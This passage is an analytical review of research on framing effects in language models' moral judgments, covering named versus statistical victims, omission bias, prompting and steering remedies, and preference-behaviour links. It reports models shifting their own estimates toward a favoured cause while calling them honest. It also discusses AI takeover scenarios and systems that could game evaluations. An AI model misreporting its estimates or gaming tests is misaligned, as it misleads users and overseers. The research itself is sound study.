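Newer models don't show consistently larger or smaller effects. Sauter and Schirmer found that later Llama and DeepSeek models responded more to changes in a scenario than earlier ones did, while later OpenAI and Anthropic models responded less. No trend is visible for named victims. Among four recent flagship models that Raiyan tested in March and April 2026, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured named children over statistical victims, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the two groups almost equally, and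 GPT-5.2 favoured statistical victims. Recent models can also give unstable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had one of the strongest biases towards answering "no" that Huang measured.

### Step-by-step reasoning

In people, deliberation seems to reduce sympathy for a named victim. Raiyan expected step-by-step reasoning to have the same effect on models, and tested this in Experiment 6 with 8,238 answers. Each model read about a named child or about statistical victims, with one of three reasoning instructions or none:

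| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | +$0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard step-by-step | $3.26 | $2.84 | +$0.42 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | +$0.29 | 0.28 |
| Think about cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

The standard instruction more than doubled the gap. Raiyan's explanation is that each sympathetic sentence in a model's justification makes another more likely, and this buildup leads to a larger gift. Raiyan acknowledges that this is untested, because testing it would require reading the models' reasoning.

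The gap between gifts to identified and statistical victims was narrower when the model was told to think about feelings than under the standard instruction, because gifts to the statistical victims rose too. This counts against emotional build-up as the cause of the gap. The feelings instruction asked the model to dwell on the victims' daily suffering, so it should have produced the most build-up and the widest gap.

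The answer format is another problem. After the instruction to reason, the prompt required an exact format that began with the donation and ended with a brief justification. A model that followed this format would write no reasoning before choosing an amount, so nothing could build up. The proposed explanation could still apply to models that reason in a separate stage before they reply.

The wording of the standard instruction suggests a simpler explanation. The instruction was to consider the impact of the donation, how many people it could help, and "the most effective use of charitable dollars". Only Rokia's letter describes what a gift would achieve, so a model following the instruction would have evidence of impact only for her. The standard instruction raised gifts to named children by 26 cents and gifts to statistical victims by one cent. Researchers could test this explanation by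 describing the same benefits in both letters.

Raiyan's fifth experiment better supports the idea of emotional build-up. Before the appeal, the prompt contained either five arithmetic problems or five questions asking for a one-word feeling about things such as "baby", "home" and holding a newborn kitten. Named children received $3.35 after the feelings task and $2.84 after the arithmetic, while gifts to statistical victims differed much less (*d* = 0.09). Emotional text earlier in a prompt can therefore increase donations to a named child.

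Raiyan also lists the arithmetic task as a remedy that cuts the effect by 84%, but that figure compares it with the feelings task, and the experiment had no neutral version. In the parts of Experiments 4 and 6 that used the same donation prompt with nothing added, named children received $2.94 and $3.00, so the feelings task probably raised donations more than the arithmetic task lowered them.

### Models trained to reason

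Raiyan reports that models trained to reason reverse the victim effect. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, which share a base model. V3 gave named children 71 cents more than statistical victims, and R1 gave them 30 cents less.

R1's reversal is fragile, however. At a temperature of zero, the model gave both groups the same amount on average. At 0.7, its average gifts add up to $14 for the five named children and $16 for the five sets of statistics, so the reversal could depend on one or two letters. Training a model to reason doesn't reliably remove or reverse the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B also reason before they answer, and both strongly favoured named children overall.

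Sauter and Schirmer made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Emotional detail shifted GPT-5.1's judgments by 3.7 points with reasoning off and 3.1 with it on, and Qwen3 8B's by 6.8 and 6.3 points. These shifts should have grown with reasoning if emotional justifications regularly built on each other. Reasoning made a clear difference in only one case. When a dilemma spelled out the good consequences of breaking a rule, Qwen3's shift fell from 17.5 points to 11.6.

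### Telling a model to maximise welfare

Only one reasoning instruction closed the gap between named and statistical victims. It told the model to consider lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and "how to maximize total welfare with limited resources". Compared with no instruction, it raised gifts to statistical victims by 40 cents and gifts to named children by 15 cents. This is better than the result Small and colleagues got from people, who became consistent by giving less to Rokia. Raiyan recommends building similar instructions into AI systems that allocate aid.

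Opposite preferences in different models can cancel out, so an average gap near zero doesn't mean that each model became invariant. Under the standard instruction, for example, Llama 3 70B Instruct strongly favoured named children and GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured statistical victims.

The result also doesn't show that the models became responsive to the number of people a gift would help, because the experiment used the instruction only with the two kinds of letter and didn't vary that number. The letters contain no costs, so a model couldn't use them to calculate lives saved per dollar.

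The models may have just followed the instruction without correcting their judgment. Writers on cost-effectiveness often criticise donors who favour one appealing child, and a model could learn from them that an instruction to maximise welfare means giving more to the people described by statistics. Suppose that, in a new pair of letters, $5 would pay for a drug that saves Rokia's life, while $5 for the national fund would pay for a leaflet. A model would favour Rokia if it had corrected its judgment, but the fund if it had only learned which answer such instructions usually call for.

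Instruction-following can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Raiyan's third experiment still favoured the named child (*d* = 0.27) despite a similar instruction. The prompt described people as "irrationally" giving more to identifiable victims and instructed the models to be consistent and do the most good. Two other prompts, which described the research without telling the models what to do, produced effects of 0.35 and 0.30. Naming specific quantities to consider therefore seems to work better than a general call for consistency.

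A charity that cares about cost-effectiveness could still benefit from a model that reliably follows such instructions. But the model's answers would show that it can apply a standard when asked, which is weak evidence about the standard it applies when nobody mentions one.

### Teaching the bias and comparing the appeals

Small and colleagues found that teaching people about the identifiable victim effect reduced their gifts to Rokia, a named child. Raiyan gave the models nearly the same lesson, but their gifts to named children did not change. Their gifts to statistical victims fell by 18 cents, which widened the gap between the two from 36 to 54 cents.

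Raiyan still presents this as a close match to the human result. A summary table of remedies also lists the effect as falling from 0.35 to 0.19, which contradicts the widening gap. The 0.19 is probably the size of the drop in gifts to statistical victims, copied there by mistake.

The models may have widened the gap because they were following the prompt, which included an instruction to answer "as a person would". The lesson then described how people react strongly to individuals and weakly to statistics, without calling this a mistake. A model that follows both parts should give less to the statistical victims. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception and gave less to named children after the lesson.

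Models still favored the named child when they compared the appeals directly. When they saw one appeal at a time, they gave the named child $2.94 and the statistical victims $2.78. When they divided $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the food crisis, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. The gap grew from 16 cents to $1.19. Kogut and Ritov's participants, by contrast, no longer preferred a single child when they saw both options.

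Raiyan describes side-by-side comparison as halving the bias, from *d* = 0.14 to 0.07. But the 0.07 comes from comparing gifts in the condition with only the named child, Rokia, to an average of $2.85 in the combined condition. That average can't be Rokia's share, which was $2.47, so the 0.07 doesn't measure how strongly the models preferred Rokia to the fund.

Comparison helped much more in Marks and Vollberg's study, where it made ratings of sums of money nearly proportional to the sums. Seeing two amounts together shows which is larger, but there is no similar fact to learn from seeing Rokia next to a general fund. A model that favors helping a particular child can also choose that child more easily when both options are available.

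### Prompts against omission bias

Lee and colleagues tested four prompts for reducing omission bias. These are the averages for eight models:

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
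| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning cut omission bias by 16 percentage points, but consistent answers rose by only half that amount because action bias rose by the other half. In Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model without reasoning, it lowered consistent answers from 84% to 75% of pairs and raised action bias from 5% to 17%.

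Stating a principle first helped most models. Excluding Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of consistent pairs rose from 66% to 76%. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, omission bias rose from 49% to 90%, and imagining the reversed situation instead raised it to 96%. Both prompts asked for the final answer in a slightly different format from the others, which may have contributed.

Asking a model to imagine the reversed situation gave the worst results of the prompts meant to make its answers consistent. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain models tend to begin with "no" and then defend that answer. This explanation fits the results, since only the two prompts that failed asked for a tentative answer first.

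They also credit the improvement to moral principles, but the evidence for this is weaker. They examined 517 pairs in which a model had shown omission bias when answering directly. With step-by-step reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 switched to action bias. The reasoning appealed to principles or duties in 61% of the pairs that became consistent, 62% of those that switched to action bias and 45% of those that stayed the same. Appeals to principle were thus more common when the answers changed, whether or not the change was an improvement.

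Hwang and colleagues got worse results from prompts of this kind. Their step-by-step prompt made decisions less stable in all three of their small models. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, became somewhat more consistent with step-by-step reasoning in Lee and colleagues' test. An instruction to be objective also made Hwang and colleagues' models more susceptible to loaded rewording, which changed between 22% and 32% of decisions without the instruction, depending on the model, and between 51% and 53% with it.

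These rates suggest that the instruction made the models' decisions almost unrelated to their original ones, since two unrelated coin tosses also differ half the time. This is a different failure from being easily swayed by wording, which would have led the models to change more decisions for strong rewording than for weak. With the instruction, even vivid phrasing changed about half of the decisions.

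### Changing a model's internal activations

Activation steering changes the values inside a model while it runs. Sauter and Schirmer recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the plain and emotional versions of each dilemma, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction for emotional detail. They gave more weight to dilemmas where the detail changed the model's answer. They could then add or subtract this direction, at strengths from −5 to +5, while the model read dilemmas not used to calculate it.

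Each unit of steering strength changed the chance of breaking the rule in an emotional dilemma by about 2.6 percentage points. Without steering, emotional detail raised that chance by about two points on these dilemmas. Steering at a strength of −5 overcorrected for this effect. The fitted trend puts the shift at about −11 points, so the model became less willing to rescue the hostages when the recording included their screams than when it did not.

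Even at a well-chosen strength, steering might not make the model answer the emotional and plain versions the same way. The published shifts compare steered answers on the emotional version with unsteered answers on the plain one. When the researchers steered the plain versions too, those answers moved by almost the same amount, about 2.8 points per unit. A developer who steered every prompt would therefore shift both answers and leave the gap between them nearly unchanged. The direction seems to control how willing the model is in general to break rules.

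Steering also lowered accuracy, though by no more than three percentage points on most tests of knowledge and language. The strongest suppression of the emotional direction had a larger effect on a test of everyday moral judgments, where accuracy fell from 71% to 59%. The model apparently uses some of the information in that direction to recognise ordinary wrongdoing, so suppressing it can make the model less responsive to harm.

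Hwang and colleagues combined steering with a prompt in a method called VALIGN, which involves no further training. They prompted the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and rely on its core values. They then pushed its activations towards those it had when asked which values guide its decisions, and removed four directions along which vivid phrasing and references to time had changed the activations.

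VALIGN reduced the share of decisions that rewording changed from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral 7B and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen2.5 7B. Its parts depend on each other. When Hwang and colleagues kept the prompt and the push towards values but did not remove the four directions, rewording about time changed 46% of Llama's decisions, compared with 30% when they used no part of VALIGN.

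The improvement in Llama is large, but it may not be specific to framing. Ordinary paraphrasing changed about 20% of the untreated model's decisions, and with VALIGN, loaded rewording changed fewer than that. VALIGN may have made the model's decisions harder to change for any reason, including good ones. That would be a problem in medical triage, where timing can matter and VALIGN removes some of the information about it.

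A low rate of changed decisions doesn't show whether a remedy has also made the model less responsive to relevant facts. Researchers could measure this by giving the model two altered versions of each case, one with new wording and one with a new fact, such as a higher number of patients who will die without treatment. If the remedy works, the new wording won't change the model's decision, but the new fact still can.

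## Do the effects show concern for descriptions and not for people?

Models that favour a named child, or answer "no" to both versions of a dilemma, may simply be making mistakes about harm. A more pessimistic reading is that they don't respond to harm at all, only to the kind of writing that usually goes with it. The argument for that reading has four steps:

1. A model's judgments shift when only the description changes.
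2. They shift too little when more people suffer, or the same people suffer more.
3. The best explanation is that the model values features of text that usually accompany harm, such as a name, a cry for help or the word "die".
4. A far more capable system with such values would serve those features and not the people.

If the argument is sound, a model could give compassionate advice today and still become dangerous as its abilities grow.

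### Whether an AI would keep a little kindness

The argument matters most to a dispute about what would happen if AI systems took control from people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would destroy it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a 2023 online exchange that the AI might not be completely indifferent.

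Christiano's hopeful case starts from the observation that people care a little about what weaker creatures want. He thought humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting their preferences. We have observed only one intelligent species, and it is slightly kind. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, in a setting where kindness to humans is useful and everyone expects it. A mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and training puts almost no pressure on it to lose a kindness that takes so few resources. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, but he objected to treating death as nearly certain.

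Soares accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he doubted that its kindness would take that form. An AI could, for example, grant everyone's wishes and leave only the most careful wishers alive and well. He also doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense, because someone willing to spend a little on one goal may spend it on a similar goal they like better. He might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that learn the meaning of friendship.

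Christiano answered that ordinary people try something else when the creatures they are helping hate the help. Soares changed his view slightly and came to think the argument plausibly supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI would keep people around and change them to suit itself, rather than kill them.

Christiano and Soares weren't discussing framing effects, but the effects bear on their dispute. Christiano's argument requires an AI's kindness to be about people, though the kindness can be biased. An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on Rokia and half as much on the children in the statistical letter would still have fed them all. An AI that spent its billionth on stories about rescued children would have something close to human kindness but leave every child hungry, which is the kind of near miss that Soares expects.

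### The clearest errors have little to do with suffering

Wording changes models' judgments, but the clearest cases come from labels and answer formats. An old model nearly always chose "(B)", for example, and newer ones lean towards "no". These biases don't show that a model values a particular letter or word. The experiments with named children and screaming hostages would be better evidence that models value signs of suffering, but the researchers usually changed the facts along with the wording. The claim that models care about descriptions and not people requires cases in which the facts stay the same and signs of suffering alone change the judgment, and such cases are scarce.

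The evidence on numbers is also too weak to show that models are concerned only with descriptions. When models judge one case at a time, their responses can stay the same or even weaken as the number of victims rises, but most models save the larger group when they have to choose between two. A response only to the tone of a disaster report would not explain that choice.

### People make similar mistakes and still care

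The wording swayed the physicians in the lung cancer example, but that is no reason to think they cared about percentages instead of patients. A physician wants to know how the operation went, and if it went badly, a favorable description of the risk is no consolation. Similarly, a donor who discovered that Rokia was invented would probably feel cheated, even though the letter would be as moving as before.

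Framing effects are therefore compatible with real concern, and biased judgments don't always indicate misdirected values. But this doesn't show that models care about anyone. We have plenty of other evidence about whether physicians and donors care about people, but for a model the disputed answers are a large part of the evidence. A model could also have learned from human writing how people express concern, and the mistakes they make, without coming to care itself.

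### A biased estimate and a mistaken target

A judgment of harm depends on what the judge believes has happened and on what the judge wants. Suppose a model scores the urgency of a report by adding the number of people in danger to a bonus of 20 points for vivid language:

urgency = *n* + 20*v*

If a model rates the harm in a vivid report higher than in a plain one about the same number of people, it might be treating vividness as a sign that the report left out some victims, and overestimating how many. Or it might attach importance to vivid accounts for their own sake. Both would produce the same scores, so collecting more ratings of finished reports can't show which explanation is right.

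The two come apart when someone can change the reports without changing the harm. Suppose a flood will kill 100 people, and officials will receive reports of 50 of those deaths. An AI system that runs the relief budget can choose one of these plans:

| Plan | Deaths | Reports of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 50 |
| Send boats with radios | 60 | 60 |
| Close the reporting office | 100 | 10 |

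The boats save 40 people, but their crews report every remaining death. A system that aims to reduce deaths would send the boats, while one that aims to reduce reports would close the office and rank doing nothing above sending the boats. The test is fair only if the system knows both the number of deaths and the number of reports. If it saw only the reports, even a system devoted to saving lives might conclude that closing the office had saved lives.

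Biased estimates can lead to deaths too. Under the urgency formula, boats would go to a vividly described village with 10 people in danger (a score of 30) before a plainly described one with 20. But a system with the right target has no reason to pay for fewer or gentler reports. If it were told that a novelist had written about the first village and an engineer about the second, it should send the boats to the second village first.

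Police departments face a version of the flood choice when their superiors judge them by crime statistics. They can lower the figures by preventing crimes or by recording fewer of them. For example, a department can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", which means it has concluded that no crime occurred. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse used this practice to develop a measure of data manipulation. In her theoretical model, monitoring can push even officials who want to serve the public into work that doesn't serve it. The way people act when they are measured may therefore reflect the measure more than their own aims. This complicates any test of a language model, because its developers have trained it on scores for its text.

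A system that has only processed text could still value things other than text, just as people know the world through their senses but care about things other than sensations. Mazeika and colleagues tried to direct their models to what the text describes. Their prompt presents two options as observations and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. A model could ignore that phrase, which researchers could check by asking it, in separate conversations, which of the two sentences it would rather read. If it gave the same answers to both questions, even when the more pleasant sentence described the worse outcome, its choices would be poor evidence about whether it values anything beyond the sentences.

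### Right answers side by side

Some models rate amounts poorly one at a time but much better side by side. A hopeful interpretation is that such a model's concern was for people all along, and it lacked a point of comparison. It could also have learned another pattern in text, such as a rule that the option that saves more lives is better.

Testing models on cases where the simple rule fails would help. One plan might send a reassuring message to 10,000 people who are already safe, while another pulls ten people out of the water. Another case could leave out the numbers, with "every family on Mill Street" in one option and "the Harris family" in the other. A model that chose well in many such cases would be tracking the people despite large changes in wording.

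A sceptic could always propose a more elaborate rule to explain the model's successes. But a model whose rule identified how many people were in danger in every new case would in effect know the number. The only remaining doubt would be whether that knowledge influences what the model does.

### Preferences that did not make models try harder

Economists can compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Alexander and Kling note that this check has no direct counterpart for language models, because "a model never pays", and they leave the question to tests of models acting as agents. A model's stated answers can also conflict with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted even the $3,000 tax, but when asked for the most that a somewhat richer household should pay, it gave median answers of only $575 to $1,650.

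In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether a model's stated preferences affect how well it works. They started from rankings they had fitted to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality from terminal illness or saving 60 giant pandas from dying.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and described what a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. For one entry, the prize was an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and for the other it was one from the bottom third. Three language models judged 8,400 such pairs without seeing the prizes. Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether anything else in the prompt could change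 the quality of the work:

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the high-ranked prizes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. The prizes had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal to make an effort had one in 25. Bigger differences in preference didn't change this, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

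Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires of the kind that motivate people and animals. The result is strong evidence against one form of motivation, but a lack of extra effort doesn't prove a lack of concern. For example, a conscientious translator might do equally careful work for every client. The models could do better work, since the appeal to effort improved it, but they may do so only when a user asks for more.

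The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, but this is less convincing because harmful prizes lowered the quality of their work in the same kind of competition. That drop could reflect concern about harm or a trained habit of withholding help on certain topics.

This experiment weakens both the pessimistic argument and the hopeful one. If a model doesn't work harder to save a thousand people, there is little reason to expect it to work harder for a vivid account of them. A preference can appear in a model's answers without becoming a goal. But Christiano's argument depends on an AI being kind enough to spend resources on helping people, and these models showed no sign of such kindness.

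### Preferences that did affect what models did

Other experiments found that models' preferences had more influence on their conduct. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five frontier models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. The rankings closely predicted the models' advice on which of two entities to support, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also predicted how the models would divide a hypothetical $100,000 (0.80 to 0.91). The models refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

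The rankings had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. In one test, correct answers to reading questions would earn a user money to donate to a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required the models to act as agents.

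"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are nearly the same question, so the very high correlations partly reflect the model answering consistently. Giving advice is still a form of behavior, though, and users may follow it, so a bias in a model's preferences could redirect donations even if the model never made an extra effort for anyone.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found an influence on work that should have been neutral. They asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend, in which an estimate above a threshold would send money to "some good cause" and a lower one would send it to "some bad cause". In other conversations, the causes were reversed. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should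 land on the good side half the time. If *p* is the share of estimates that do so, then:

bias = 2(*p* − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, with 58% of its estimates favouring the good cause. The Claude models often revised their estimates until the figures crossed the threshold, while still describing the estimates as honest.

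These models acted on a preference, but it isn't clear that they did so for anyone's benefit. The phrase "good cause" identifies no people, so a favourable label was enough to change the estimates. The bias persisted when Betley and colleagues named UNICEF instead, and it was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. All these results could be explained by a general pull towards whichever outcome sounds better, or by a mixture of concern for charity and concern for the user's dignity.

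Kimi K2.5 was in both this study and the competition experiment, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain the contrast between the two. Moving a number past a threshold takes little work and determines where the money goes, while writing a better essay takes more work and only improves the chance of winning.

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues measured persistence more directly by telling models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counting the attempts. Models tried more often for recipients they had rated more highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were only about 15 recipients, so the lowest correlation could easily be due to chance. Still, the number of attempts is better evidence of motivation than a rating, because nobody asked the models to try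 harder for the recipients they liked.

Evidence from games points in the other direction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering direct questions than in strategic play. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that also found large gaps between models' stated preferences and their choices. This evidence suggests that a model's ratings of harm are an unreliable, though still relevant, guide to how it would act.

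### Agents that handle aid

Giving agents control of aid would test their concern more directly, but the existing projects had other purposes. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) describes a simulated disaster in which patients arrive over time and language models decide who gets scarce hospital beds. The researchers built it to study demographic bias and whether a second model reviewing the decisions would catch it. In the same simulator, they could vary how vividly the notes describe identical injuries.

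In 2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public project, also chose a charity and ran a campaign to raise real money for it. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Both charities run programmes that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, so the agents might have weighed cost-effectiveness or repeated a familiar list.

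More capable agents raised only $510 the following year. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the fall mainly to human viewers, the main source of donations, losing interest. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how hard the agents tried, and an even poorer measure of their reasons for trying.

### What greater capability would change

The last step of the pessimistic argument depends on the difference between a biased estimate and a mistaken target. Greater capability should help a system with the right target, because it will estimate harm more accurately, but it makes a system with the wrong target better at getting the wrong thing. Larger models' judgments are already steadier, on the whole, when only the wording changes. Improvement on framing tests can't settle which target a system has, though, because greater capability could also make it better at giving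 researchers the answers they hope for.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that shares every human value except the desire for novelty, and so makes people live the same "best" day over and over. Yudkowsky and Soares use this scenario, which they don't expect to happen, to argue that one missing value can ruin the future once a system is powerful enough to achieve its goals exactly.

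Valuing descriptions might not crowd people out completely, though. Suppose a system values both how well people fare (*P*) and how many happy accounts of people exist (*D*), with weights *a* and *b*, and each grows in proportion to what the system spends on it. If these are separate values with diminishing returns, its utility could be:

*U* = *a* ln *P* + *b* ln *D*

To maximise this, the system spends a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its budget on people. Even if *a* is only a millionth of *b*, people get about a millionth of the budget, which may be all that Christiano's case needs. But the system might treat happy accounts as a substitute for happy people:

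*U* = ln(*aP* + *bD*)

It then puts all its resources into whichever gives more value per unit of resources. Stories take few resources to produce, so unless *a* is much larger than *b*, people get nothing. Soares described this situation, in which a small budget disappears because a better option is available.

None of the experiments on framing or vividness shows which formula is closer to the truth. Both formulas also assume a system that consistently pursues what it values, and the competition experiment gives some reason to doubt that current models do.

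### An experiment that would separate the readings

Researchers could put an agent in charge of a simulated relief budget for several villages with different numbers of people in danger, and give it some control over the reports it receives. A coin toss would decide whether a novelist or an engineer wrote about each village, so vividness would carry no information about the harm. The instructions should tell the agent only to manage the budget, because if they told it to minimise deaths, the experiment would mostly test obedience.

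| Situation | Agent with a biased estimate of harm | Agent that values descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that a coin toss chose each writer | Stops favouring vividly described villages | Continues to favour them |
| It can pay to check how many people are in danger | Pays when the answer could change where it sends help | Has no reason to pay |
| It can pay to have the reports toned down | Refuses, because nobody would be safer | Pays, if it wants fewer distressing accounts |
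| It can save people whom no report will ever mention | Saves them | Ignores them |

An agent could still choose correctly because it recognised a test of its values. Betley and colleagues found that most models identified the note about the bet as an attempt to manipulate them. The reports would therefore need to be mixed in with a lot of ordinary work, such as invoices and delivery schedules.

The failing money transfer could help distinguish concern for people from merely giving correct answers. Researchers could make the tool that sends aid fail every time and count the agent's retries, while independently varying how many people the transfer would save and how vividly the request describes them. If the agent retried more when more people could be saved, and vividness had no effect, that would be good evidence of concern for people. If it retried more for vivid requests regardless of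 the number, that would support the pessimistic reading, especially if it also paid to have reports toned down. If neither number nor vividness affected its retries, its ratings of harm would probably have little to do with what it tries to achieve.
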